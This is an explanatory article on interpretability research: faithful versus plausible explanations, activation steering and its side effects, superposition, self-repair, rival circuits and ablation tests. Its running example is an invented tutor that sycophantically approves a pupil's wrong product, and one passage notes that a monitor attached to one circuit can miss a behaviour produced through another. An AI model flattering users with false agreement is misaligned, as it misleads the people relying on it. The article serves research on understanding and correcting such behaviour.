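# Explaining AI behaviour faithfully and measuring the side effects of changing it

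## What a faithful explanation, a mitigation and a side effect are

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program predicts text well. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, so when it does something unwelcome, its developers have to investigate why. The account they arrive at is an explanation. A mitigation is a change they then make to the model to make the behaviour rarer. It may also alter behaviours or abilities that they meant to leave alone, and those changes are its side effects. A behaviour here is any tendency in a model's outputs that someone can score, such as refusing requests.

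In an invented example, a company runs a homework tutor built on a language model. When a pupil asks for 17 × 6, the tutor answers 102. When a pupil writes "I got 112 for 17 × 6, is that right?", the tutor says that 112 is right and praises the work. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The company wants the tutor to stop doing this without changing in any other way.

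### From text to the next word

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so the numbers for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

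Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, set out:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention update + MLP update

The running list at each position is the residual stream, and activations are all the numbers the model computes while processing a text. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The tutor's sycophancy therefore means that "Yes" is a more likely next token than "No" after the pupil's message.

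Because the layers work by addition, an experimenter can remove one contribution or add an extra one, then run the rest of the computation.

### Features, circuits and ablation

Each number in the list is a neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons at once, most often a direction in the space of activations, and call such a pattern a feature if it stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that changing its strength should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Here "feature" always means the pattern inside the model, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means the thing in the world that the pattern represents, such as a curve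 or the Golden Gate Bridge.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features. It is a second network, and its task is to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the list of activations, z holds the strength of each feature, D(z) is the rebuilt list, and λ sets the price of using features at all. The first term punishes errors in the rebuilding and the other pushes most of the strengths to zero. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is strong and gives it a label. Nothing in this procedure checks that the original model makes any use of the feature, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features it yields may play no causal role.

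A circuit is a set of model components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. One well-known circuit completes repeated sequences. For example, given A B C A B, it predicts C. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads. In a small two-layer model, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so B is recorded at the position of C. At the second B, a head in the second layer finds the position where B was recorded and raises the probability of C.

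Researchers test whether a behaviour depends on a component by ablating it, which means replacing its activations with zeros, an average, or the values it takes on a different input. If the behaviour weakens, the component was necessary. They can also keep the supposed circuit and replace everything around it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit was sufficient. In the tutor's case, an engineer might replace one attention head's activations with those from a message that asks for 17 × 6 without proposing an answer. If the tutor now replies 102, its agreement with the proposed answer depended on something this head carried.

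### Plausible and faithful

Suppose the company asks the tutor why it accepted 112, and the tutor writes that it checked the multiplication and found no error. The reply is fluent and fits the output, but it may have no connection with the computation in the model's layers that produced that output.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew on earlier work to give the field its usual terms for distinguishing convincing explanations from accurate ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful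 explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would rely on it for a legal decision, whereas an implausible one would at least prompt doubt.

Jacovi and Goldberg's advice on testing follows from the definitions. People's ratings of an explanation's quality are not evidence that it is faithful, because anyone who could tell that it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanation is not evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model relied on.

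They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. There is still no settled way to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task and model.

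### The same answers by different steps

An explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. For example, one procedure for adding the whole numbers from 1 to n keeps a running total. For n = 4, it passes through 1, 3 and 6 before reaching 10. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, so it passes through 20 before reaching 10. Both give the same answer for every n, so the answers alone cannot show which procedure was used.

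Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards. Behavioural faithfulness requires that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires that their steps match, so the explanation's intermediate values at each layer should be close to the model's activations. The explanation "It keeps a running total" is behaviourally faithful to both adding procedures but explanatorily faithful to only one. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, stress that the match may be approximate and is always relative to some set of inputs. For example, an account of the tutor that fits arithmetic questions may fail on essay feedback. Researchers disagree about whether a model has only one correct breakdown into steps, and Williams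 and colleagues doubt that it does.

The difference matters in practice when someone changes the system. If someone removes the ability to multiply, the procedure that uses the formula fails, but the one that keeps a running total still works. An engineer who had mistaken one procedure for the other would have predicted the effect of this change incorrectly, even after predicting every earlier output correctly.

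Some common tests of faithfulness cannot catch this mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg found that one group of these tests assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The adding procedures contradict this assumption. One such test is the fidelity score, the share of cases in which the explanation, run as a small model, reproduces the original model's decisions. A high score establishes behavioural faithfulness on the cases tried, but not whether the explanation and the original model follow the same steps.

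### Ways to change a model

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model, whatever its purpose, and a mitigation is an intervention that aims to reduce an unwanted behaviour. Developers mostly choose among these:

- Instructions: text placed in front of the conversation, such as "Check every calculation before you reply." The weights stay as they are. Barez and colleagues note that this often works better than more invasive methods, though a model can lose its grip on instructions in long conversations.
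- Steering: adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. The weights again stay the same, and the effect ends when the addition does.
- Fine-tuning: further training on new examples or rewards, which changes the weights. The company could train the tutor on conversations in which a tutor corrects mistakes politely.
- Unlearning: training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities, for instance about making weapons. It suits the tutor badly, since there is no body of knowledge to take out.
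- Model editing: a direct change to selected weights, meant to alter a few specific facts. An edit could strengthen the fact that 17 × 6 is 102 and leave the tutor just as agreeable about 17 × 7.

Steering has a compact formula:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and position, v is a list of the same length that gives the direction, α sets how far to push, and h′ is the result, which the model then uses in place of h. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, but to take an example with two, if h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, then h′ = (5, 5).

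The direction usually comes from contrasting examples. For the tutor, the company would collect pairs of texts, one in which the speaker holds to a correct answer under pressure and one in which the speaker gives way. It would record the activations at one layer for each text, average them within each group, and subtract the average for giving way from the average for holding firm. Adding the resulting v as the tutor writes should make it give way less often.

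The value of α means little unless we know the length of v, because doubling v and halving α leaves αv unchanged. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the length of v at 1 and multiplies αv by a further factor that puts different layers on a common scale.

### Side effects

Ong and colleagues call the behaviour that they steer the source behaviour and every behaviour that they score afterwards a target behaviour, whether or not the engineer meant to change it. They call a change in the source behaviour the self-effect and a change in any other behaviour a cross-effect. The cross-effects are the side effects of steering. For example, they cite the finding that a model steered to be more concise can also seem less expert.

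A side effect of an intervention is a change in a behaviour or ability that the intervention was not meant to change. A model may lose general ability, so that it makes more errors in arithmetic, writes worse code or produces broken sentences. According to Barez and colleagues, early model editing methods caused substantial damage of this kind, and newer methods have largely reduced it. A model may also stay as capable as before but behave differently, for example by refusing more requests, hedging more or no longer giving explanations. Tests of knowledge or skill can detect lost ability but will usually miss a shift in behaviour, because a model used as a tutor can become curt and still do arithmetic correctly.

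A shift also need not be harmful. If a mitigation for sycophancy also makes the tutor admit more often that it is unsure, that is a side effect, and quite possibly a welcome one. Lost ability can be mistaken for a shift, because a model steered too hard starts to produce garbled text, which scores low on politeness, helpfulness and many other traits. Ong and colleagues guard against this by first finding, for each direction, the range of α within which the text stays coherent, and measuring only within that range.

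### Why a mitigation needs an explanation

The tutor's answer of 112 has at least two possible explanations. The model may never work out the product when the message already contains an answer, and instead copy the pupil's number. Or it may calculate 102 internally, but a general tendency to please the user outweighs that result. Both explanations fit every transcript the company has.

The two explanations predict different results from a fix. If the pull towards pleasing is the cause, steering against it should produce corrections, but the company should also expect a colder tone and perhaps a tutor that argues with pupils who are right. If the tutor is copying, the same steering will cool the tone without fixing the error. Training the tutor to do the sum before it replies would fix the error but make its answers longer. A company that believes the wrong explanation will choose the wrong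 fix and then monitor the wrong behaviours for side effects.

This is the practical use of what philosophers call a mechanistic explanation, one that shows how parts and their activities produce a result. Williams and colleagues point out that knowing which components are responsible for a behaviour makes clear how it could be changed. General accounts of how interventions work can mislead in the same way as accounts of a single behaviour. For example, Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between steering directions accounted for at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, although engineers have assumed that similar directions have similar effects.

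Trial and error is often enough to fix a particular behaviour. A developer can write an instruction, see whether the tutor improves, and keep the instruction if it does. But the wording already reflects a guess about the cause. "Check every calculation" suits a tutor that copies, and "do not flatter the pupil" suits one that tends to give pleasing answers. Success does not confirm the guess, because a change can produce the desired result in a way nobody intended. Steering, for example, can act on several features at once.

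Conversely, Barez and colleagues caution that even an explanation that has passed causal tests does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Models often have more than one way to produce the same output, so when an engineer disables one component, others may compensate. The company could be right about why its tutor agrees with mistakes and still fail to stop the behaviour, so it has to measure the result whichever explanation it believes.

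## Why the inner workings of a model resist accurate explanation

A model's behaviour is hard to explain because of how its computation is arranged, even though its developers can read every weight and record every activation. Many concepts share the same numbers, other components compensate when an experimenter removes one, and incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Searching among the possible explanations also takes a lot of computation, and even a complete account of the parts may not explain how the whole model behaves.

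### More features than dimensions

A model can read each feature without interference from the others if every feature has its own perpendicular direction. But a list of 768 numbers has only 768 perpendicular directions, and text involves far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies small networks that fit in more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

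Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Spread three directions evenly around a circle:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store features, the network adds up the directions of those that are present. To read a feature, it multiplies the stored list by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and sums the results. If only a is present, the stored list is (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the others. Many networks turn negative numbers into zero at the next step, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If a and b are both present, the list is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads as 0.5, half the correct value. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0), the same list as when none are present. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

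Neither of the two neurons in this example stands for a single feature. The first takes the value 1 when a is present and −0.5 when b or c is present, so changing it changes the readings of all three. Steering also affects more than one feature. If b is present and an engineer adds direction a, the reading of b falls from 1 to 0.5. This side effect comes from geometry alone and can occur even when a and b are unrelated in meaning.

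### Components that compensate

Ablation estimates what a component does by removing it and measuring how much the behaviour weakens. The estimate is often wrong because removing the component also changes how the rest of the model works.

The best-known case comes from GPT-2, an early language model, and a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) found attention heads that move the correct name to the output. They also found backup heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main heads. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described similar compensation after removing a whole layer and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it further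 under the name self-repair.

Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score for "Mary", and a backup head adds 2 points when the first is removed. The score then falls by only 1 point, so an experimenter who takes the fall as the head's contribution reports a third of the true figure. If the backup made up the full 3 points, the score would not fall at all and the head would seem irrelevant. This can happen without any part of the model detecting the damage, because later layers read the running list that earlier layers have written to. A component that adds a name only when the list lacks one will become active once the usual source is gone.

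Ablation can also mislead when no component changes its activity. If two routes to the same answer are both active, cutting either one makes little difference. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that behave somewhat like this. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy on the name task at 99.8 per cent or above, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, worse than choosing between the two names at random. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore have made all three seem unimportant.

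### One small network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) worked with networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the function perfectly. An explanation had to identify the simpler logical steps the network goes through and the neurons that carry them out.

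Researchers can start by looking for the part of a network that does the computation. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in the network, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that still made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1, or AND, which gives 1 only when both are. To do this, they had to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1, and there was often more than one way to decide. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if every activation above 0.3 counts as 1, but AND if only those above 0.7 do. Either choice can fit with some interpretation of later neurons. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations, which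 makes 45,543 in total.

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for the neurons that implement it. One recipe for XOR is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". To check whether certain neurons hold the value of "A or B", the experimenter runs the network on one input, say (0, 0), and records those neurons. The experimenter then runs it on (0, 1) and overwrites the same neurons with the recorded activations. In the recipe, this swap changes "A or B" from 1 to 0 and so changes the final answer from 1 to 0. If the neurons really hold that value, the network's answer should change in the same way. The score for such a test is the intervention interchange accuracy:

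IIA = swaps after which recipe and network give the same answer / all swaps

Two binary inputs have four combinations, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 swaps for each intermediate value. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and accepted only perfect scores, yet they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm. A minimal mapping is a way of placing an algorithm's steps in the network, with redundant variants excluded.

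Most of these explanations contradict one another. They describe different steps, or put the same steps in different neurons, even though they all address the same behaviour at the same level of detail. However, when Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas that another XOR network's depth allowed, they ruled out all but four. Preferring simpler explanations did not reduce the candidates to one, and the researchers doubt that a single extra neuron would be a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

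As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates, because there were too many larger circuits to check.

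Training a network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations instead. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then showed no significant change. They had expected a fall because a network with more to do should use its activations more efficiently. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so we cannot infer from the XOR counts how many explanations to expect in them.

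The problem also appeared in a slightly more realistic case. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which were small enough to search in full, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for counterexamples. Chen and colleagues did this in GPT-2 with a search that learns which connections between components to keep. It minimises

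fidelity loss + λₛ · sparsity loss + λ꜀ · completeness loss + λₒ · overlap loss

The first term penalizes wrong answers by the circuit, the second penalizes keeping many connections, and the third penalizes circuits whose removal leaves a model that can still do the task. The last term, which they added, penalizes reusing connections from a circuit the search has already found. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

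On the name task, the search produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored 100 per cent when run alone. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections that either used. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Eight other tasks gave similar pairs, with overlaps between 5.1 and 11 per cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that one task can have many distinct mechanisms, and they attribute this to superposition. Each connection adds to a shared total, and so many sets of connections are possible that very different sets will add up to nearly the same total. Small differences in the total don't change which of two names the model chooses, so these sets give the same answers.

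Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the circuits overlap more than the 4.1 per cent figure suggests. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits for the name task, but those 11 alone scored over 90 per cent. Three of them, the same three as in the ablation test above, scored 86.7 per cent. When the researchers removed these three from circuits they had already found, accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent on average, close to chance. When they barred the search from using the three, it found no circuit for the whole task that scored above 80 per cent. It found accurate circuits without them only after the researchers split the task in two according to the order of the names. A few connections therefore mattered much more than the rest, although none was indispensable for every version of the task.

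Two circuits can also differ in their connections and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was pure copying. Each model was given five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control mixture. They extracted a circuit three times for each condition in each model, 75 in all.

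Judged by their connections, the circuits looked specialised. Those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands in every model, for example 0.385 against 0.366 in the largest, where 1 would mean identical circuits. If a circuit for rare words contained special machinery for rare words, the connections found only in that circuit should help with rare words and do little for common ones. Makou and colleagues therefore started from the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on each kind of input:

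transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

The supposedly specialised connections also helped on the other conditions. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the circuit's own condition and 0.733 on the others, or 97 per cent as large. In the smaller models, the gain on the other conditions was between 81 and 96 per cent as large.

Repeating the extraction showed the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the others' test data as on its own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the core shared by all five lacked. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between runs on words from different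 frequency bands. In those four models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs used words from the same band.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test would have detected a real one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One rule was to copy from the prompt and the other was to recall a memorised answer, and the first token indicated which to use. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same procedure gave a transfer efficiency of about −0.06 for these models, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller repetition of the main experiment, on subject-verb agreement, again found different circuits whose connections transferred broadly.

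Makou and colleagues call the mismatch phantom specialization. Their evidence does not settle whether a model runs several independent pathways or the search picks arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. It also does not rule out differences inside a component or between positions in the text, because the method cannot detect them. Nor does it refute Chen and colleagues, whose circuits overlapped by about 4 per cent, whereas even the least similar models in the Pythia study averaged 37 per cent between bands. Both groups agree that finding one circuit does not show that it is the only one, but they disagree about whether a second circuit is a second mechanism. The answer depends on whether a mechanism is identified by its connections or by what it does when someone intervenes on it.

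### Smaller groups that do the same job

Researchers can change a model's answer by changing a group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of the group they need to change. He used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model must identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the correct one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

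Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Size of the smallest subset that did so, across questions | Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

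Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer had a small lead, and for 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern is tentative and should be tested again. He also searched only within the chosen 12, so a question without a second subset there might have one elsewhere in the model.

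The groups of neurons were fairly specific to their questions. Rephrasing a question hardly changed the ranking of the subsets by effect, but the same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, 12 neurons passed several common tests but carried no detectable information about the answer. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed. The neurons took nearly the same values for every question, so the model depended on their signal but apparently did not use it to tell cities apart.

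The study is small. It has one author, covers models with under 2 billion parameters, and uses at most 11 questions per model in the main experiment. It also examines ways to change an answer, and a set of neurons that can change an answer is not necessarily the one that normally produces it.

### The cost of searching

Yavuz could test every subset because he had limited himself to 12 neurons. Forty neurons would have had about a trillion subsets. The computation graph that Makou and colleagues used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 80,581 connections. A circuit can include or leave out each one, so the number of possible circuits has more than 24,000 digits.

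Researchers therefore rely on shortcuts. The method behind the 75 Pythia circuits, called ACDC, goes through the connections in order and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount. Every deletion affects the next measurement, so the order matters. There is no principled order for the attention heads within a layer, and when Chen and colleagues varied it on the name task, the resulting circuits contained 608 different connections, of which only 174 were in every circuit. Other decisions by the analyst have similar effects, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) calls the resulting multiplicity of circuits perhaps the greatest challenge in finding them. Even with this shortcut, extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 hours of computation on graphics processors, or nearly 10 hours per circuit, for models that are very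 small by current standards.

A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be tractable. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route across a road network without trying them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether similar shortcuts can exist for finding circuits in a model. Méloux and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that such problems are inherently hard to compute, and suggest that research on model internals may therefore face fundamental limits. Even so, quick methods could often find a useful circuit, though there might be no general guarantee that it is the smallest or the only one.

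### When the parts do not explain the whole

In one sense, a complete low-level account of every language model already exists. The weights and the rules of arithmetic determine how the model scores each possible next token, and anyone with the weights can trace every multiplication. For the homework tutor that accepted 112 as the product of 17 and 6, such a trace would show exactly how "Yes" scored higher than "No" in that conversation, but the company could not learn from it whether the tutor will also accept a wrong date in a history essay.

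Holtzman and colleagues (2023) argue for studying language models as complex systems, in which a full description of the parts may still not explain what the whole does. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. This happens because of the spacing of the cars and the reaction times of the drivers, which a perfect description of the engines would not include.

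Makou and colleagues connect their results to two similar arguments from outside AI. Noble (2011), drawing on models of heart cells, argues that no level of description has priority in explaining causes. Hoel and colleagues (2013) argue that a coarser description can sometimes capture a system's causal interactions better than a finer one. On this view, the hundreds of different connections in the Pythia circuits may be the wrong level of detail, and "it finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next" may explain all of the circuits better.

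But a coarse description can also hide failures. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues tested the strictly shared core this way, its accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model. When they kept only the selected connections, it was between 0.12 and 0.62. The circuit had looked more complete than it was because the first test included connections that were not part of it. The complex-systems argument is a reason to look for higher-level explanations, but those explanations still need checking against the internals, because the transcripts fit both "the tutor copies the pupil's number" and "the tutor wants to please".

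### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own findings. If an explanation predicts what the model will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Wu and colleagues (2024) had already used this reply in a dispute with Makelov and colleagues (2023), who warned that some interventions can work by activating normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered in part that their explanations were still useful for prediction and manipulation.

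The reply is sufficient for some purposes. A company that wants to know how its tutor will handle ordinary arithmetic questions can use any explanation that has predicted such answers reliably. An engineer who wants to push an answer in a certain direction needs only one set of neurons that does it, even if other sets would also work. Both can easily check whether they succeeded by looking at the outputs.

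An explanation that covers only one circuit is much weaker when an engineer wants to remove a behaviour, because the engineer has to block every circuit that can produce it. If a model has two circuits for flattering users and the engineer knows about only one, disabling that one may change nothing, or may suppress flattery only on the inputs that happened to be in the test. Monitoring has the same weakness, since an alarm attached to one circuit for a dangerous behaviour won't go off if the model produces the behaviour through another.

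The reply also doesn't cover predictions about changes that nobody has tried. Two of the 85 XOR circuits give identical outputs but lead to opposite predictions about what happens when someone removes a part that only one of them uses. The same is true of the two procedures for adding whole numbers. Side effects raise the same difficulty, because they depend on what else uses the parts that an intervention alters, and rival explanations point to different parts.

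Some people need to know why a model did something. For example, a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending may have to know whether the defendant's address played a part. If two valid explanations predict the model's outputs equally well but only one includes the address, the judge still doesn't know whether it did.

For purposes like these, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every omitted component with causal evidence. They also recommend testing each explanation against several criteria. They leave open whether any realistic standard would single out one explanation.

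## How to test an explanation drawn from a model's internals

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same model, so an explanation deserves little confidence until someone has tried to refute it. The most useful tests are interventions, in which the experimenter uses the explanation to predict how altering certain activations will change the output, makes the alteration, and compares the result with the prediction. A wrong explanation can pass any one of these tests, so researchers combine several.

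### A claim that can fail

The explanation "the tutor copies the pupil's number" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which part of the model does the copying or when. A testable version might be that when a message contains a wrong product, eight named attention heads carry that number into the tutor's answer, whoever proposed it. If this is right, the tutor should accept fewer wrong answers without those heads. It should also accept the number when asked, "A worksheet gives 17 × 6 = 112. Is that right?" The rival explanation, that the tutor tends to please the pupil, predicts a correction here because the pupil has no stake in the number. A prediction shared by both explanations would not help to choose between them.

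Before running anything, the experimenter should also write down the prompts, the measure and the result that would count as failure, because it is easy to justify a weak result afterwards. For *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) fixed the thresholds and drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome, before the main experiment began.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The basic tests are to ablate the part and to ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues turn them into scores:

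necessity = 1 − (score with the part ablated / normal score)

sufficiency = score with everything else ablated / normal score

Suppose the tutor normally accepts 80 of 100 wrong answers. With the eight heads ablated, it accepts 24, so necessity is 1 − 24/80 = 0.70. With everything except those heads ablated, it accepts 60, so sufficiency is 60/80 = 0.75. These would be respectable results because, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. A component with a low necessity score may still contribute to the behaviour, because other components may have compensated for its loss.

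Both ratios mislead when guessing already scores well. If a task offers two choices, a useless circuit gets half the answers right, and its sufficiency comes out at about 0.5. A better measure in such cases is the share of the gap that the part closes between a run on an altered input, where the model can only guess, and a normal run:

recovery = (score with the part − score on the altered input) / (normal score − score on the altered input)

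If a model's normal accuracy is 0.98, guessing gives 0.50 and the circuit reaches 0.74, then sufficiency is 0.76 but recovery is only 0.50. Recovery is unreliable when the altered input hardly changes the score, because its denominator is then close to zero and the result can be very large or negative.

An average can also hide how much a part's effect varies between prompts. An effect of 0.9 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest has the same average as an effect of 0.09 on all of them. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some minimum.

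Specificity compares the effect on the behaviour in question with the effects on others:

specificity = size of the effect on the target / sum of the sizes of all measured effects

If ablating the heads cuts acceptance of wrong answers by 56 points, acceptance of right answers by 10 and polite replies by 4, specificity is 56/70 = 0.80. Without the politeness measurement, specificity would be 56/66 = 0.85. The score can therefore look better just because the experimenter measured fewer other behaviours.

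### What to put in place of the missing part

An experimenter who removes an attention head's output has to replace it with other values, because later layers still require an input. The usual replacements are zeros, an average, or values from another input (resampling), and they can give very different results.

Suppose one head outputs a single number, and the lead of "Yes" over "No" equals that number minus 8. The head outputs 11 on a message that proposes 112, 8 on a message that proposes nothing, and 10 on average over all messages.

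| Replacement | Head's output | Lead of "Yes" | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −8 | 11 |
| Mean over all messages | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Resampled from a message with no proposed answer | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Zero ablation assumes that an output of zero carries no information. In this example, the head never outputs less than 8, and the later computation is adjusted to that. Setting the output to zero therefore removes a constant along with the information, which greatly overstates the head's role in sycophancy.

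Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average, which keeps the part that is constant across inputs. The method relies on the average being neutral, and whether it is depends on which inputs the experimenter averages over. If every message in the average contained a wrong answer, the replacement would preserve the signal under study. The average may also be a value the model never produces. For example, a neuron that is +1 on half of inputs and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0. Conmy, an interpretability researcher, has commented that zero ablation is not a great baseline but is easier to explain, because mean ablation requires saying where the mean comes from.

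Resampling inserts values that the model does produce, but it measures only what differs between the two inputs, and it brings in information from the second one. If both messages proposed wrong answers, the head's output might hardly change, and the head would seem irrelevant. In Yavuz's experiment, zeroing the capital-city neurons did much more damage than swapping in their values from another question.

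A claim about particular information should be tested by resampling from an input that differs only in that information. A second method is still worth running, because the two results may differ in an informative way. For example, if zero ablation has a large effect and resampling has a small one, this suggests that the part supplies a near-constant signal that the model depends on for every input.

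### Swapping values between inputs

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part without showing what the part carries. To test what it carries, the experimenter runs an interchange intervention, which swaps activations between inputs and checks for a specific change. For example, the experimenter can take the eight heads' activations from "I got 114 for 17 × 6" and insert them while the tutor processes "I got 112 for 17 × 6". If the heads carry the proposed number, the tutor should now approve 114. If it switches to 102 or produces garbled text, the heads affect the output, but the prediction has failed. If 41 of 50 swaps give the predicted number, the score is 41/50 = 0.82. Researchers applied the same measure to the XOR networks.

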